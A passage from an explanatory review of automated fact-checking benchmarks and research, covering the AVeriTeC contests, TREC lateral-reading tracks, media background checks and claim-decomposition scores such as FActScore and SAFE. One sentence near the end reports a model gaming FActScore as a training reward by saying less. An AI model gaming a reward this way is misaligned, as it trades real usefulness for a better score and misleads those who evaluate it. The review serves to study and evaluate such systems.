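The best matching is A with 2, B with 1 and C with 3, which totals 1.00, so u is 0.33 and a correct verdict counts. If the system had submitted only A, its best total would have been 0.50 and u 0.17. A correct verdict would have scored nothing, even if A alone was enough to judge the claim. The rule therefore favours systems that submit a lot of evidence.

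Scoring evidence by word overlap also favours familiar wording. To show that South Africans drink more alcohol than people in neighbouring countries, one annotator might look up the country's rank in Africa and another the litres drunk per person. Both approaches are sensible, but their answers share few words.

For the 2025 contest, the organisers replaced word overlap with scoring by a language model. The model splits the reference evidence into single facts and counts how many the system's evidence supports. To pass, the system's evidence must support more than half of them, or at least four if the reference contains six facts.

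### Results from 2024 to 2026

The AVeriTeC team has run a public contest, or shared task, each year. It supplies a *knowledge store* of roughly a thousand web pages for each claim, so entrants don't have to pay for a commercial search engine. These include the pages the annotators used and some deliberately irrelevant ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test claims | 2,215, text | 1,000, text | 352, text with images |
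| Evidence rule | Word overlap of at least 0.25 | More than 0.5 of reference facts | At least 0.3 of reference evidence |
| Limits on systems | None on model size | Downloadable models, one graphics card, one minute per claim | None on model size |
| Winning team | TUDA_MAI | CTU AIC | HUMANE |
| Winner's main model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Winner's score | 63% | 33.2% | 54.5% |
| Organisers' baseline | 11% | 20.2% | 11.4% |

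The 2024 winner worked much like the standard pipeline. GPT-4o wrote questions about the claim, a retrieval program found relevant passages, and GPT-4o answered the questions and gave the verdict (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). Many of the top teams said that writing questions worked much better than searching for the claim itself.

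*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 winner, CTU AIC, searched the knowledge store using only the claim, then had one model write the questions, answers and verdict together from the results. The system therefore wrote the questions after it had the evidence, although they look like the record of an investigation.

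The fall from 63% to 33% does not mean that systems got worse, because the claims were newer, the models had to be small, and the evidence rule had changed. Model size is probably not the main reason for the fall. When the organisers put GPT-4o into the 2025 winner's system, without tuning it, the score dropped to 26.9%. The same team's GPT-4o system had scored 50% the year before.

In 2026 the contest moved to claims that combine text and pictures. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning system, HUMANE, repaired the knowledge store by using an automated browser to recover pages that the organisers' software had failed to read. This added 24% more text about the claims and 16% more about the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote questions and answers one round at a time, so that later questions could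 depend on earlier answers. The runner-up, which used Gemini 3 Pro, scored 53.7%, three claims behind. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are out of date as a measure of what AI systems can do.

Systems did far worse on the two rarer verdicts, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. In 2024 the winner scored 73% on refuted claims, 64% on supported ones, 19% on conflicting evidence and 12% on not enough evidence. In 2025 no system exceeded 10% on either of the rarer verdicts, and in 2026 the winner scored zero on not enough evidence. Few claims have these verdicts, so a team loses little by ignoring them. One of the top five teams in 2024 stopped its model from choosing either one, because the model chose them too often. That helps in the contest, but fact-checkers need to be able to say that the evidence is insufficient. "Masks don't work", as applied to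 the Cochrane review, is the sort of claim that needs one of these verdicts.

Numbers were also hard. The 2025 winner scored 17% on numerical claims and 40% on claims about events and their properties.

### What plain accuracy looks like

Because the AVeriTeC score combines evidence and verdict, it can understate how accurate a system's verdicts are. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports verdict accuracy alone on the benchmark's 500 development claims, which researchers use for tuning. The 2024 winner got 72.4% right, the runner-up got 75.2%, and GPT-4o with no evidence got 53.2%.

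The paper's list of systems leaves out a program that always answers "refuted". Since 61% of the development claims are refuted, that program would have beaten GPT-4o working from memory. The retrieval systems scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o did from memory, but only 11 to 14 points higher than the program would have.

### Other languages

AVeriTeC is in English. The widest multilingual comparison is by Saju and colleagues, who gathered 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and asked five models, without search, to label each one true, false or none. GPT-4o was the most accurate on the claims it answered, at 73.3%, but it declined to judge 43% of the full set, so it gave a correct verdict on only about 42% of all the claims. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, declined only 10% and was 63.8% accurate on the rest.

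Performance varied widely by language. GPT-3.5, an older model that the researchers analysed in more detail, was wrong on 49.9% of Serbian claims, 46% of Arabic ones and 12.5% of Dutch ones. All five models also did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims phrased as opinions. GPT-4o, for example, scored 64.8% on factual claims and 78.8% on opinions. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models' verdicts depend partly on a claim's tone and plausibility, which would explain why they miss falsehoods that sound sober.

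The models date from 2024 or earlier and could not search, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best multilingual systems of 2026 perform. CheckThat!, a long-running European contest, has moved towards tasks closer to newsroom work. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) lists tasks on finding the scientific source behind a web claim, checking claims about numbers and time, and writing a complete fact-checking article. Some of these tasks are in several languages.

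### Whose verdict counts as correct

The reference verdicts in these benchmarks are themselves judgements. In AVeriTeC, annotators chose each verdict from the evidence they had collected, and could depart from the fact-checkers' published verdict. When a second group of annotators repeated the evidence-gathering for 100 claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found agreement of κ = 0.619. They used a version of κ in which two people choosing among four labels are expected to agree by chance a quarter of the time, so this corresponds to agreement on about 71% of claims. The best 2024 systems therefore matched the reference verdicts about as often as the second group of annotators did, although the annotators could read the published fact-check and the two figures come from different sets of claims. Professional fact-checking organisations also often choose different labels for the same claim.

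Benchmarks that reduce fact-checkers' ratings to two labels, true and false, can still differ on which label a rating gets. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, tested models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims and counted "Half True" as true in their two-label version. Saju and colleagues counted it as false. Half True makes up 19.8% of the claims in the first study, so a model that scored 100% on them under one rule would score about 80% under the other.

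### Answers that leak or that the model remembers

A system tested on an old claim may find the published fact-check, or may have been trained on it. Finding it makes the task much easier. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025), larger models judged claims accurately when given a related fact-checking article. Without the article, all three models tested did worse than RoBERTa, a small, older model trained for the task, and adding text from Google or Wikipedia didn't help.

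Benchmark builders try to keep fact-checks out of the evidence, with partial success. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the answers in AVeriTeC's development set came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had already covered the same claim. In 2024, an error in date formats let pages published after the claims, including fact-checks, into the knowledge store for some of the newer claims. Systems averaged 30% on the part of the test with the error and 27% on the part without it. The leak may not explain the difference, because one team that used Google instead of the store also scored higher on the affected part.

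Blocking fact-checking sites also doesn't exclude ordinary news published after the claim. Sahitaj and colleagues excluded well-known fact-checkers and any search result containing words such as "debunk". One claim they used comes from a June 2017 *New York Times* editorial, which said that a map circulated by Sarah Palin's political action committee incited the shooting of a congresswoman. The search results for that claim still include an August 2017 page reporting that the newspaper had issued a correction, which reveals the answer.

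Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how pages published after a claim affect a model's verdicts. They worked out publication dates for AVeriTeC's evidence. Of the 2,232 answers with a trustworthy date, 18.8% came from pages published after the claim. On claims labelled supported or refuted, a model got 78.2% right using only pages from before the claim, and 84.4% using all the evidence. Lu and Setiawan attribute about half of the gap, 3.1 points, to hindsight itself. The restriction also left many claims with no evidence, because most pages had no reliable date. On QuanTemp++, a benchmark of numerical claims with few late pages, the restriction made almost no difference.

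Memory is harder to measure. The obvious test is to compare how well a model does on claims from before and after its training ended, but the results conflict. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, found that a model did worse on newer claims, while the other tests found the opposite.

| Test | Model or system | Older claims | Newer claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saju and colleagues, no search | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 80.5% |
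| Saju and colleagues, no search | GPT-3.5 | 66.1% | 79.8% |
| Saju and colleagues, no search | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| *CANDY*, split at 2023 | A language model alone | 78% | 71% |
| Cao and colleagues, split at January 2025 | HUMANE (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 53.3% | 72.7% |

The last figure is based on only 22 newer claims, of which HUMANE got 16 right, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Cao and colleagues think evidence about recent events may be easier to find. That cannot explain Saju and colleagues' results, because their models did not search. They suggest that companies may have fine-tuned the commercial models on later data, or that some newer claims concern older events.

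A change in the mix of claims could also produce the improvement. In AVeriTeC, 57% of claims in the training set, which ends in August 2020, were refuted, compared with 72% of the test claims from 2024. If other collections of fact-checks shifted in the same way, any model inclined to answer "false" would seem to improve over time. A before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against memory unless the researchers match the claims by verdict and subject.

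Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then asked again with the names of people, places and organisations hidden. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of supported claims that the model correctly judged fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy changed little because the model now called nearly everything false, and most of the claims were false. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 67.9%.

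This shows that the model's correct "true" verdicts depended on knowing the names. It is weaker evidence that the model had memorised outcomes, because hiding names can leave a claim that even a fact-checker couldn't assess. For example, the software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so one masked claim said that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine against an unnamed person. A comparison model trained before the events provides stronger evidence of memorisation, because its results changed in the opposite direction when the names were hidden.

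What a model remembers from training can also affect retrieval. HUMANE's 2024 and 2025 systems had a model write an imaginary fact-check of each claim, then searched for passages resembling it. If the real fact-check was in the model's training data, the imaginary one can repeat its findings and steer the search towards them. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) tested for this by looking for reference evidence in such model-written text, and found it more often for FEVER than for AVeriTeC, which has newer and less familiar sources.

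### A correct verdict on poor evidence

The evidence rule is meant to stop systems from earning credit for lucky guesses, but in 2024 the automatic evidence score barely reflected quality. Entrants rated samples of one another's evidence from 1 to 5, and their ratings of how well the samples covered the reference evidence had a correlation of only 0.005 with the automatic score. One submission scored highly because its wording was similar to the reference, even though its figures contradicted it. In 2025, when a language model judged the evidence, the correlation rose to about 0.40.

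In 2026, the judge's agreement with human raters was 0.31, well below the modest 0.50 between two human raters. Agreement was lowest, at 0.06, on entries from the winning team, HUMANE. The team submitted only text, which human raters often found sufficient, while the reference evidence sometimes included the image.

The raters also gave the verdict they would reach from each system's evidence, which tests more directly whether the evidence justified the system's answer. When the raters thought there was too little evidence to decide, the systems had still answered "supported" or "refuted" 72% of the time in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The samples were small, and the raters were competitors rather than fact-checkers, but many systems evidently gave firm verdicts that their own evidence could not support. An unsupported "refuted" verdict would still match the answer key if the claim happened to be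 false.

The systems were better at reporting what their sources said. For each of the four leading entries in 2024, the organisers read 20 answers that software had flagged as possibly unsupported by the cited page. They found that the page supported all 20 of the winner's answers, and 19, 17 and 12 of the other three entries' answers. They did not test whether the cited pages were reliable.

### Work done before the system starts

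Before a claim enters a benchmark, a journalist has decided that it is worth checking and can be checked, and an annotator has rewritten it to make sense on its own. AVeriTeC also excludes predictions, personal opinions and claims that depend on pictures or video. A person asking a chatbot about a half-remembered rumour has done none of this preparation. Some benchmark claims are still hard to interpret. To refute "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks", for example, a checker has to discover that the worry is about a chemical taken from sharks to make the vaccines.

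The knowledge store helps systems even more, because the organisers built it with searches based on the annotators' questions and answers. Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this matters on 20 claims. Searching the web for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6 of them, and searching with questions written by a model found it for 9. Questions written by annotators, who had read the fact-check, found it for 16, and the full set of searches used to build the store found it for 19. CTU AIC could win in 2025 by searching for the claim alone because other people's questions had already brought the right pages into the store. The contest therefore largely doesn't measure whether a system knows what to look for, the skill that set the fact-checkers apart in Wineburg and McGrew's study.

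### People and models on the same claims

None of these benchmarks has tested professional fact-checkers and models on the same claims under the same conditions. The fact-checkers, or annotators working from their articles, supply the verdicts used to score the models, so the benchmarks do not measure the fact-checkers' own accuracy.

*CANDY* comes closest to this comparison, but it grouped its human participants by education and did not test them as professional fact-checkers. On claims from before 2023, people working alone were right 58% to 73% of the time, depending on their level of education, and the model alone was right 78% of the time. People who could consult the model were right 79% to 85% of the time, so even the least educated group did slightly better than the model alone. Those with both the model and the web reached 81% to 88%. The model therefore beat unaided members of the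 public on these claims, which is much easier than beating a fact-checker who has a browser, a telephone and an editor.

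## Tests of whether models investigate a source as an expert would

AVeriTeC gives entrants a claim and a collection of web pages already retrieved using other people's questions. To test whether a model knows what to look for, researchers have to give it a whole article and let it choose what to look up. Zhang and two colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada organised such contests in 2024 and 2025 at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs yearly shared tasks on search technology.

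### What ordinary readers ask

Before the first contest, Zhang ran a pilot study to find out what people ask about a news article. Sixteen participants, mostly students, read three articles and wrote down what they would need to know to judge how trustworthy each one was. They then watched a seven-minute video on lateral reading and did the same with three more articles. The number of questions about a source's credibility rose from 23 to 105, and the number about what others said on the subject rose from 4 to 21. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of the increase may come from practice.

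Participants also asked for basic background. One, reading about a letter from former intelligence chiefs, wanted to know what the Hunter Biden laptop scandal was. A system that only checks claims would not help that reader, who needed the background to follow the article.

### The 2024 contest

The TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track used 50 news articles from 43 outlets. For each article, a system had to write ten questions that a reader should ask, most important first and none longer than 120 characters. Four groups, including the organisers, submitted 19 runs (a run is one system's full set of answers), all generated by prompting language models such as GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral.

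Six assessors graded the questions. A question earned the top grade of 4 if its answer could reverse a reader's opinion of the article and a single web page could probably supply that answer. Questions that made no sense without the article counted as 0, as did those that would not help anyone judge it. The main score gives more credit for putting good questions first:

score = (1 / 18.17) × Σ gₚ / log₂(p + 1)

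Here gₚ is the grade of the question in position p (1 to 10), and 18.17 is the total for ten perfect questions. A grade of 4 adds 4 points in the first position but only about 1.2 in the tenth.

| Best run from each group | Mean grade (out of 4) | Score (out of 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h2oloo | 2.80 | 0.735 |
| Organisers | 2.13 | 0.577 |
| porties | 2.27 | 0.574 |
| uwclarke | 1.63 | 0.461 |

Only the winning group, h2oloo, used a prompt that specifically told the model to question the credibility of the sources an article mentions, and Zhang thinks this probably helped. The organisers gave GPT-4 the assessors' own instructions, which explain lateral reading in general terms, and it scored much lower. The comparison is rough because the two groups also used different models and methods, but it suggests that models, like the people in the pilot, write more questions about sources when told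 to.

The scoring probably favoured this approach too. The organisers had planned to penalise repeated questions, but dropped the penalty after some assessors marked repeats inconsistently. A system could therefore get full marks twice for asking about the same journalist's record in different words.

Across all runs, about half of the questions earned a 3 or a 4. The share was around 80% on the three easiest articles and under 20% on the three hardest. The easy articles named many experts, organisations and surveys, which gave the models obvious things to ask about. For example, assessors liked the question of whether Steve H. Hanke is a credible expert on cryptocurrency. On a hard article about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, models asked which laws protect whistleblowers, which is relevant to the subject but doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust the article. Only one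 assessor graded each article, so some of the variation may come from differences in strictness.

### Finding documents that answer the questions

In the second part of the contest, systems searched about 87 million English web pages for documents that would answer the entrants' questions. The assessors chose the questions they thought most useful to a reader, usually five per article, and graded the documents the systems found. The best run scored 0.700 on a similar scale, and a standard keyword search scored 0.511. In most runs, the first useful document was usually at or near the top of the list.

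The failures mostly involved questions that left out a crucial name. For example, keyword search failed on "Does the 100-page report from Moab City exist?" until the organisers' system added terms from the article such as "Gabby Petito", the name of a woman whose disappearance had made national news. The search then found at least six very useful documents.

Zhang concludes that finding documents is a fairly mature technology and that knowing what to ask is the harder problem. The two scores alone do not show this, because a perfect score for questions required ten excellent ones, whereas a perfect score for retrieval only required putting the best available documents first. The organisers also excluded questions with fewer than three useful documents, so the retrieval result applies only to questions that the collection could answer well. Aslett and colleagues found that searching can mislead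 people when useful documents are scarce. The assessors also graded whether a document answered the question, but not whether its publisher was trustworthy.

### How experts' questions differ from models' questions

Before grading anyone else's questions, the assessors wrote their own. Most articles had lists from three assessors and the rest had lists from two, which made 138 lists in all. Zhang compared these with the best run from each of the four groups by counting shared words. Each list became a set of words, without endings or common words such as "the", and the overlap between two lists was their Jaccard similarity:

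J = (number of words in both lists) / (number of words in either list)

The average similarity was 0.165 between two assessors' lists, 0.169 between an assessor's list and a model's, and 0.210 between two models' lists. If two lists are the same length, a similarity of 0.165 means that they share about 28% of their words, and 0.210 means about 35%.

Zhang concludes that models ask a narrower range of questions than experts do, and that getting them to ask what experts would ask is the main unsolved problem. The first conclusion has reasonable support, although at least two of the four runs used versions of GPT-4, which would make their lists more alike. The second does not follow from these numbers, because a model's list was as similar to an expert's as another expert's was. The low overlap may only mean that there are many good questions to ask about an article. Counting shared words also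 misses paraphrases such as "Who funds this site?" and "Where does the publisher's money come from?", which have no words in common.

The grades, unlike a word count, give some indication of which questions the models missed. According to Zhang, the harder articles included those whose problems were not apparent from the text, so a reader would have had to search before knowing what to ask. Zhang therefore suggests letting models search the web before they write their questions.

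### The 2025 contest

For the next contest, the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track, the organisers changed how they judged the quality of questions. Assessors spent several hours researching each article on the open web, then wrote a rubric listing the questions a reader should ask, with short answers and a weight for each question's importance. The 30 rubrics contain 236 questions and 551 answers. Systems again wrote ten questions per article, but their main task was now to write a short report, with citations, on what a reader should know about the article.

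A system's coverage is the weight of the rubric questions it asked, divided by the total weight of all the rubric questions. Zhang's example is an opinion article in *The Spectator* by Steve Milloy, who argued that the media had been wrong about the Canadian wildfires. The questions below come from Zhang's sample rubric, but the weights and the system are invented, and the calculation ignores partial matches.

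| Rubric question | Weight | Did the system ask it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the author? | 3 | No |
| What does research say about wildfires and climate change? | 3 | No |
| Have Canadian wildfires been declining since 1980? | 2 | Yes |
| What kind of publication is *The Spectator*? | 1 | Yes |
| How does fine particulate matter affect health? | 1 | Yes |

The system asked three of the five questions but its coverage is only 4/10, or 0.40, because it missed the two most important ones. The strongest run in the real contest averaged 0.354, or about a third of the questions by weight.

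Assessors scored each report by how many of the rubric answers it supported and how many it contradicted. For the wildfire article, one expected answer is that the number of fires may have fallen but the area burned has grown. The best system had an average support score of 0.230 and a contradiction score of 0.013, which means its reports rarely conflicted with the experts' findings but left out most of them.

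Neither score has a realistic maximum of 1. The 2024 lists suggest that a second expert would also have missed many of the first expert's questions. Reports could have at most 250 words, and the average rubric had 18 answers, which leaves about 14 words for each. The scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for measuring how far models fall short of experts. They also date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models.

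Zhang and colleagues released an automatic judge so that later systems could be evaluated without new human assessors. The judge is a language model that applies the same rubrics, though experts still had to decide what mattered in each article. For any two runs, the judge agreed with the assessors about which was better roughly 94% of the time for reports and 84% for questions (Kendall's τ of 0.872 and 0.678).

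### A system that searches in rounds

The system with the best reports was the organisers' own, running on GPT-4.1. Zhang built it to imitate a lateral reader, with a separate component for each part of the work:

1. A model reads the article and writes search queries about the things a careful reader would investigate.
2. A retriever looks for relevant passages with a keyword search, reorders them with a neural ranking model, and has a language model select the best.
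3. An evaluator, also a language model, judges whether the evidence is sufficient for a well-informed assessment of the article. If it isn't, the system returns to the first step and writes new queries.
4. Once the evaluator is satisfied, another model writes the ranked list of questions.
5. A last model writes the report, using those questions as a guide and citing the passages.

The main advance over the earlier tool ReadProbe is the loop. ReadProbe wrote all five of its questions before it searched, so it never used what it had found to decide what to ask next (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023). Users could click a button to say they liked an answer, and Zhang and Pradeep report very positive feedback, but they did not test whether the tool improved anyone's judgement.

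Searching in rounds is closer to what Wineburg and McGrew saw fact-checkers do. It also addresses the problem with the hard articles of 2024, because the system can learn something about the author before it chooses its final questions. But the software makes the model search, so a good result does not mean that GPT-4.1 has the habit of searching this way. The system's designers also designed the contest and wrote the assessors' guidelines, so they probably knew better than most entrants what the rubrics would contain.

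### Background checks on the publisher

Looking up the publisher is the easiest part of lateral reading to standardize, since the same few things matter for almost any outlet. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, proposed that after a system retrieves a document, it should run a second search for information about the publisher. The system then writes a *media background check*, a short summary of the publisher's ownership, funding, audience, known biases and record with fact-checkers.

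As a benchmark, Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 checks on publishers, written by people at Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website. To write a new check, Schlichtkrull's system ran seven fixed searches about the publisher. A small model extracted an answer to a preset question from each result, and a larger model added the answers to the check one at a time.

The generated checks left out most of the facts in the human-written versions. GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7% of them from memory and 26.1% with search, while Llama 3 8B went from 24.4% to 25.1%. The scoring was noisy, giving a human-written check only 84.1% when compared with itself, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. Search added about three percentage points for GPT-3.5 and less than one for Llama, although Schlichtkrull describes the benefit as large. In ten checks that Schlichtkrull read closely, the most common omissions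 were names, such as the editor's, but some checks also left out failed fact-checks, which matter much more to a reader.

Schlichtkrull then tested whether even these incomplete checks were useful to 11 researchers who work on automated fact-checking and related subjects. Each answered ten questions using two web pages that disagreed, and received background checks for a random selection of the questions. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with the checks and 2.88 without, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The questions also seemed slightly easier to answer with the checks, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some participants looked up the publisher themselves when they had no background check. The checks mainly saved these experts time on something they already knew how to do, and the effect on ordinary readers could be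 larger or smaller.

In the test on models, GPT-4 answered questions from a single web page, once with a background check and once without. The same researchers made 220 comparisons between the answers. They preferred the answer with the check 165 times and the one without it 26 times, with 29 ties. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading (1.57 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). The benefit to their understanding of the topic was much smaller (69 against 56, with 95 ties), and it disappeared when the page came from a trustworthy source.

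Neither experiment scored the answers for accuracy. An answer that mentions a publisher's ties to a government may seem more careful whether or not its conclusion is right. A warning about the source also had a large effect in Schlichtkrull's later tests with misleading documents, which measured what models did. In all of these tests, the model got the information about the source without having to ask for it.

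Another limitation, which Schlichtkrull acknowledges, is that a background check relies on other web pages, which may themselves be untrustworthy. Checking those would require yet more pages, so readers and models have to start by trusting some sources.

### How models rate news outlets

Some models can judge a publisher without looking anything up. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets' accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. Depending on the model, the answers matched NewsGuard's ratings for 85% to 97% of the outlets it considered unreliable. The models were less consistent on reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini wrongly called 32% of them unreliable,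 and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. All six made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets, perhaps because their training data often combined right-wing language with misinformation.

The models did nearly as well with only an outlet's web address as they did with its homepage. Loru and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of outlets of a given kind that a model finds with how often it is right when it identifies one. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with the address alone, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. So most of what the models needed was already in their memory.

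Loru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models substitute plausible associations for real evaluation. That may be too harsh, because people also rely on memory when they recognise a publisher, and Caulfield's first move is to ask whether the source is familiar. Memory is much less useful for an outlet that is new or has recently changed hands, which is when a fact-checker would search. The study also analysed the keywords that models gave to justify their ratings, such as "sensationalism" and "conspiracy". These are weaker evidence of how the models reached those ratings, since a model can give a reason that did not influence its answer.

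To compare procedures, the researchers had agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 people without relevant training follow the same steps. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, rated the outlet on each criterion, and decided whether it was reliable. Of the 27 Italian outlets that both groups assessed, the agents identified every unreliable one but also rejected many reliable ones. People's answers were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first, but the agents usually put transparency about ownership in their top three, while people often placed it last and paid more attention to the writing.

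The agents considered a site's ownership, as fact-checkers do, but the procedure had them read vertically. They used the site's own pages to judge whether it clearly declared its owners and funders. Minimumwage.com, the lobbying site in Wineburg and McGrew's study, named a parent organisation on its "About" page and might have done quite well by this criterion.

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, tested agents that could search the web. Gemini searched for 23% of 71 outlets and GPT for 20%. The models would probably have searched more often otherwise, because the prompt described search as a fallback. It also banned looking up human ratings or opinions of the outlet, which are much of what a lateral reader would look for. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models have the habit of lateral reading.

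### Giving readers background or a verdict

Zhang's systems do not label articles as trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zhang argues that readers may want to see the evidence behind a judgement and can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same background. If readers learn from a report that Milloy is known for rejecting the scientific consensus on climate change, some will trust the article less, but those who share his doubts may trust it more.

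An objection to withholding verdicts is that many people who ask a chatbot about a claim just want an answer. When the claim is narrow and the evidence is clear, as with the claim that the Cochrane review showed masks don't work, the system would also be holding back a verdict it has good reason to give. Research on corrections gives some support to this objection. Zhang cites reviews that found fact-checks usually make people's beliefs more accurate, though the effect varies with the subject and with what people believed before.

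A report without a verdict still isn't neutral, because someone has to choose which facts about Milloy to include. Zhang's sample report mentions his "close and long-standing financial ties to oil companies", which most readers would take as a reason to doubt him. Zhang also warns that people may question an article closely but accept a generated report about it uncritically. The DRAGUN results make this a practical concern, because a report that omits most of what the experts considered important can still be well written and fully cited.

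Zhang describes a randomised trial in which Bink and colleagues tested a chatbot that guided people through evaluating search results instead of answering their questions. People engaged with it and reflected on their own thinking, but their answers were not significantly more accurate, partly because chatting left less time to read the results. Zhang's own evaluations measured how well the questions and reports matched what experts wanted, but not whether readers made better judgements with them. For a single checkable claim, a verdict with its evidence seems the better default, since readers can still investigate if they want to. Zhang's approach makes more sense for a whole article, where a single label would have to cover many different claims.

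## Experiments on splitting a claim into parts

A long article or chatbot answer makes many claims, and a single verdict on all of them doesn't show which ones are wrong. Researchers usually have a program split the text into claims, check each one and combine the results. This *decompose-then-verify* method is now a standard way to measure the accuracy of language models' answers, but several experiments have found that it can make verdicts worse.

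### How the method works

Most systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. A language model rewrites the text as a list of *atomic claims*, short sentences that each state one fact.
2. The model restores missing context, for example by replacing "his" or "the film" with a name, so that each claim makes sense on its own.
3. A program searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim.
4. A *verifier*, usually another language model, judges whether the evidence supports the claim.
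5. The program combines these judgements into a score or a verdict.

*CREDENCE* (2026) explains why splitting a claim might help. If a verifier judges a three-part claim all at once, strong evidence for two parts can make it overlook the evidence against the third. Judging the parts separately exposes the false one, but the verdict still depends on how the program combines the results. *CREDENCE* describes its rule for this in two incompatible ways, once as a majority vote among the parts and once as a rule that a single false part refutes the whole claim. Under a majority vote, a claim with one false part out of three would pass.

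*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) combines the parts' scores using the harmonic mean, a compromise that low scores pull down sharply. If a verifier scores four parts at 0.95 and a fifth at 0.05, and anything above 0.5 counts as supported, the claim passes on the ordinary average (0.77) but fails on the harmonic mean (0.21). If the fifth part scores 0.30, the harmonic mean is 0.66 and the claim passes, even though the verifier rates that part as probably false.

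### Scores for long answers

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known score of this kind. It is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a chosen source supports:

FActScore = (1/n) × Σ s(a)

Here n is the number of atomic claims, and s(a) is 1 if the source supports claim a and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, scores 0.80. A model's overall score is its average over all the questions it answers.

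The researchers asked models for biographies and had paid annotators check them against Wikipedia. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A rule that required every fact to be supported would have failed all those sentences without showing which facts were unsupported.

FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so an answer with 19 correct background details and one false main point scores 95%. It also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by saying less. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened when FActScore was used as a training reward.

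In 2024, Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added a term for recall, which here means how much the answer covers. If S is the number of supported claims, n the number of all claims and K the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer, then:

P = S / n

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

If K is 20, an answer with four claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.2, so it scores 0.33. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has P = 0.8 and R = 1, so it scores 0.89. FActScore would rank the four-claim answer first.

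The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses the same formula and sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models it compares. The recall term therefore measures whether an answer contains about as many facts as other models' answers, but not whether they are the facts a reader needs. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the judge.

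An answer can also get a low score even if few of its claims are false. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 3%. The other 42% were inconclusive, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", which removes a distinction that fact-checkers need.

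### SAFE and the crowd workers

SAFE attracted attention because its developers called it "superhuman". DailyAI reports that the system, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreed with paid crowd annotators on 72% of claims and cost a twentieth as much. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. SAFE's overall accuracy would be about 93% and the crowd's at most 79% if both were right whenever they agreed, but a sample of disagreements can't show whether they were.

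The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" here might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", since no expert fact-checkers took part. Later research gives his objection some support. UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense*, which summarises work by VeriScore's lead author, reports that crowd workers and automatic scores often missed factual errors that subject experts reliably found. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, cite a test of other automatic checkers in which the best, GPT-4 with Google Search, had an F1 score of only 0.63 at identifying false claims. SAFE's result suggests that software could replace crowd workers for this task in 2024, but it doesn't show how SAFE would have compared with a newsroom's fact-checkers.

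### How splitting goes wrong

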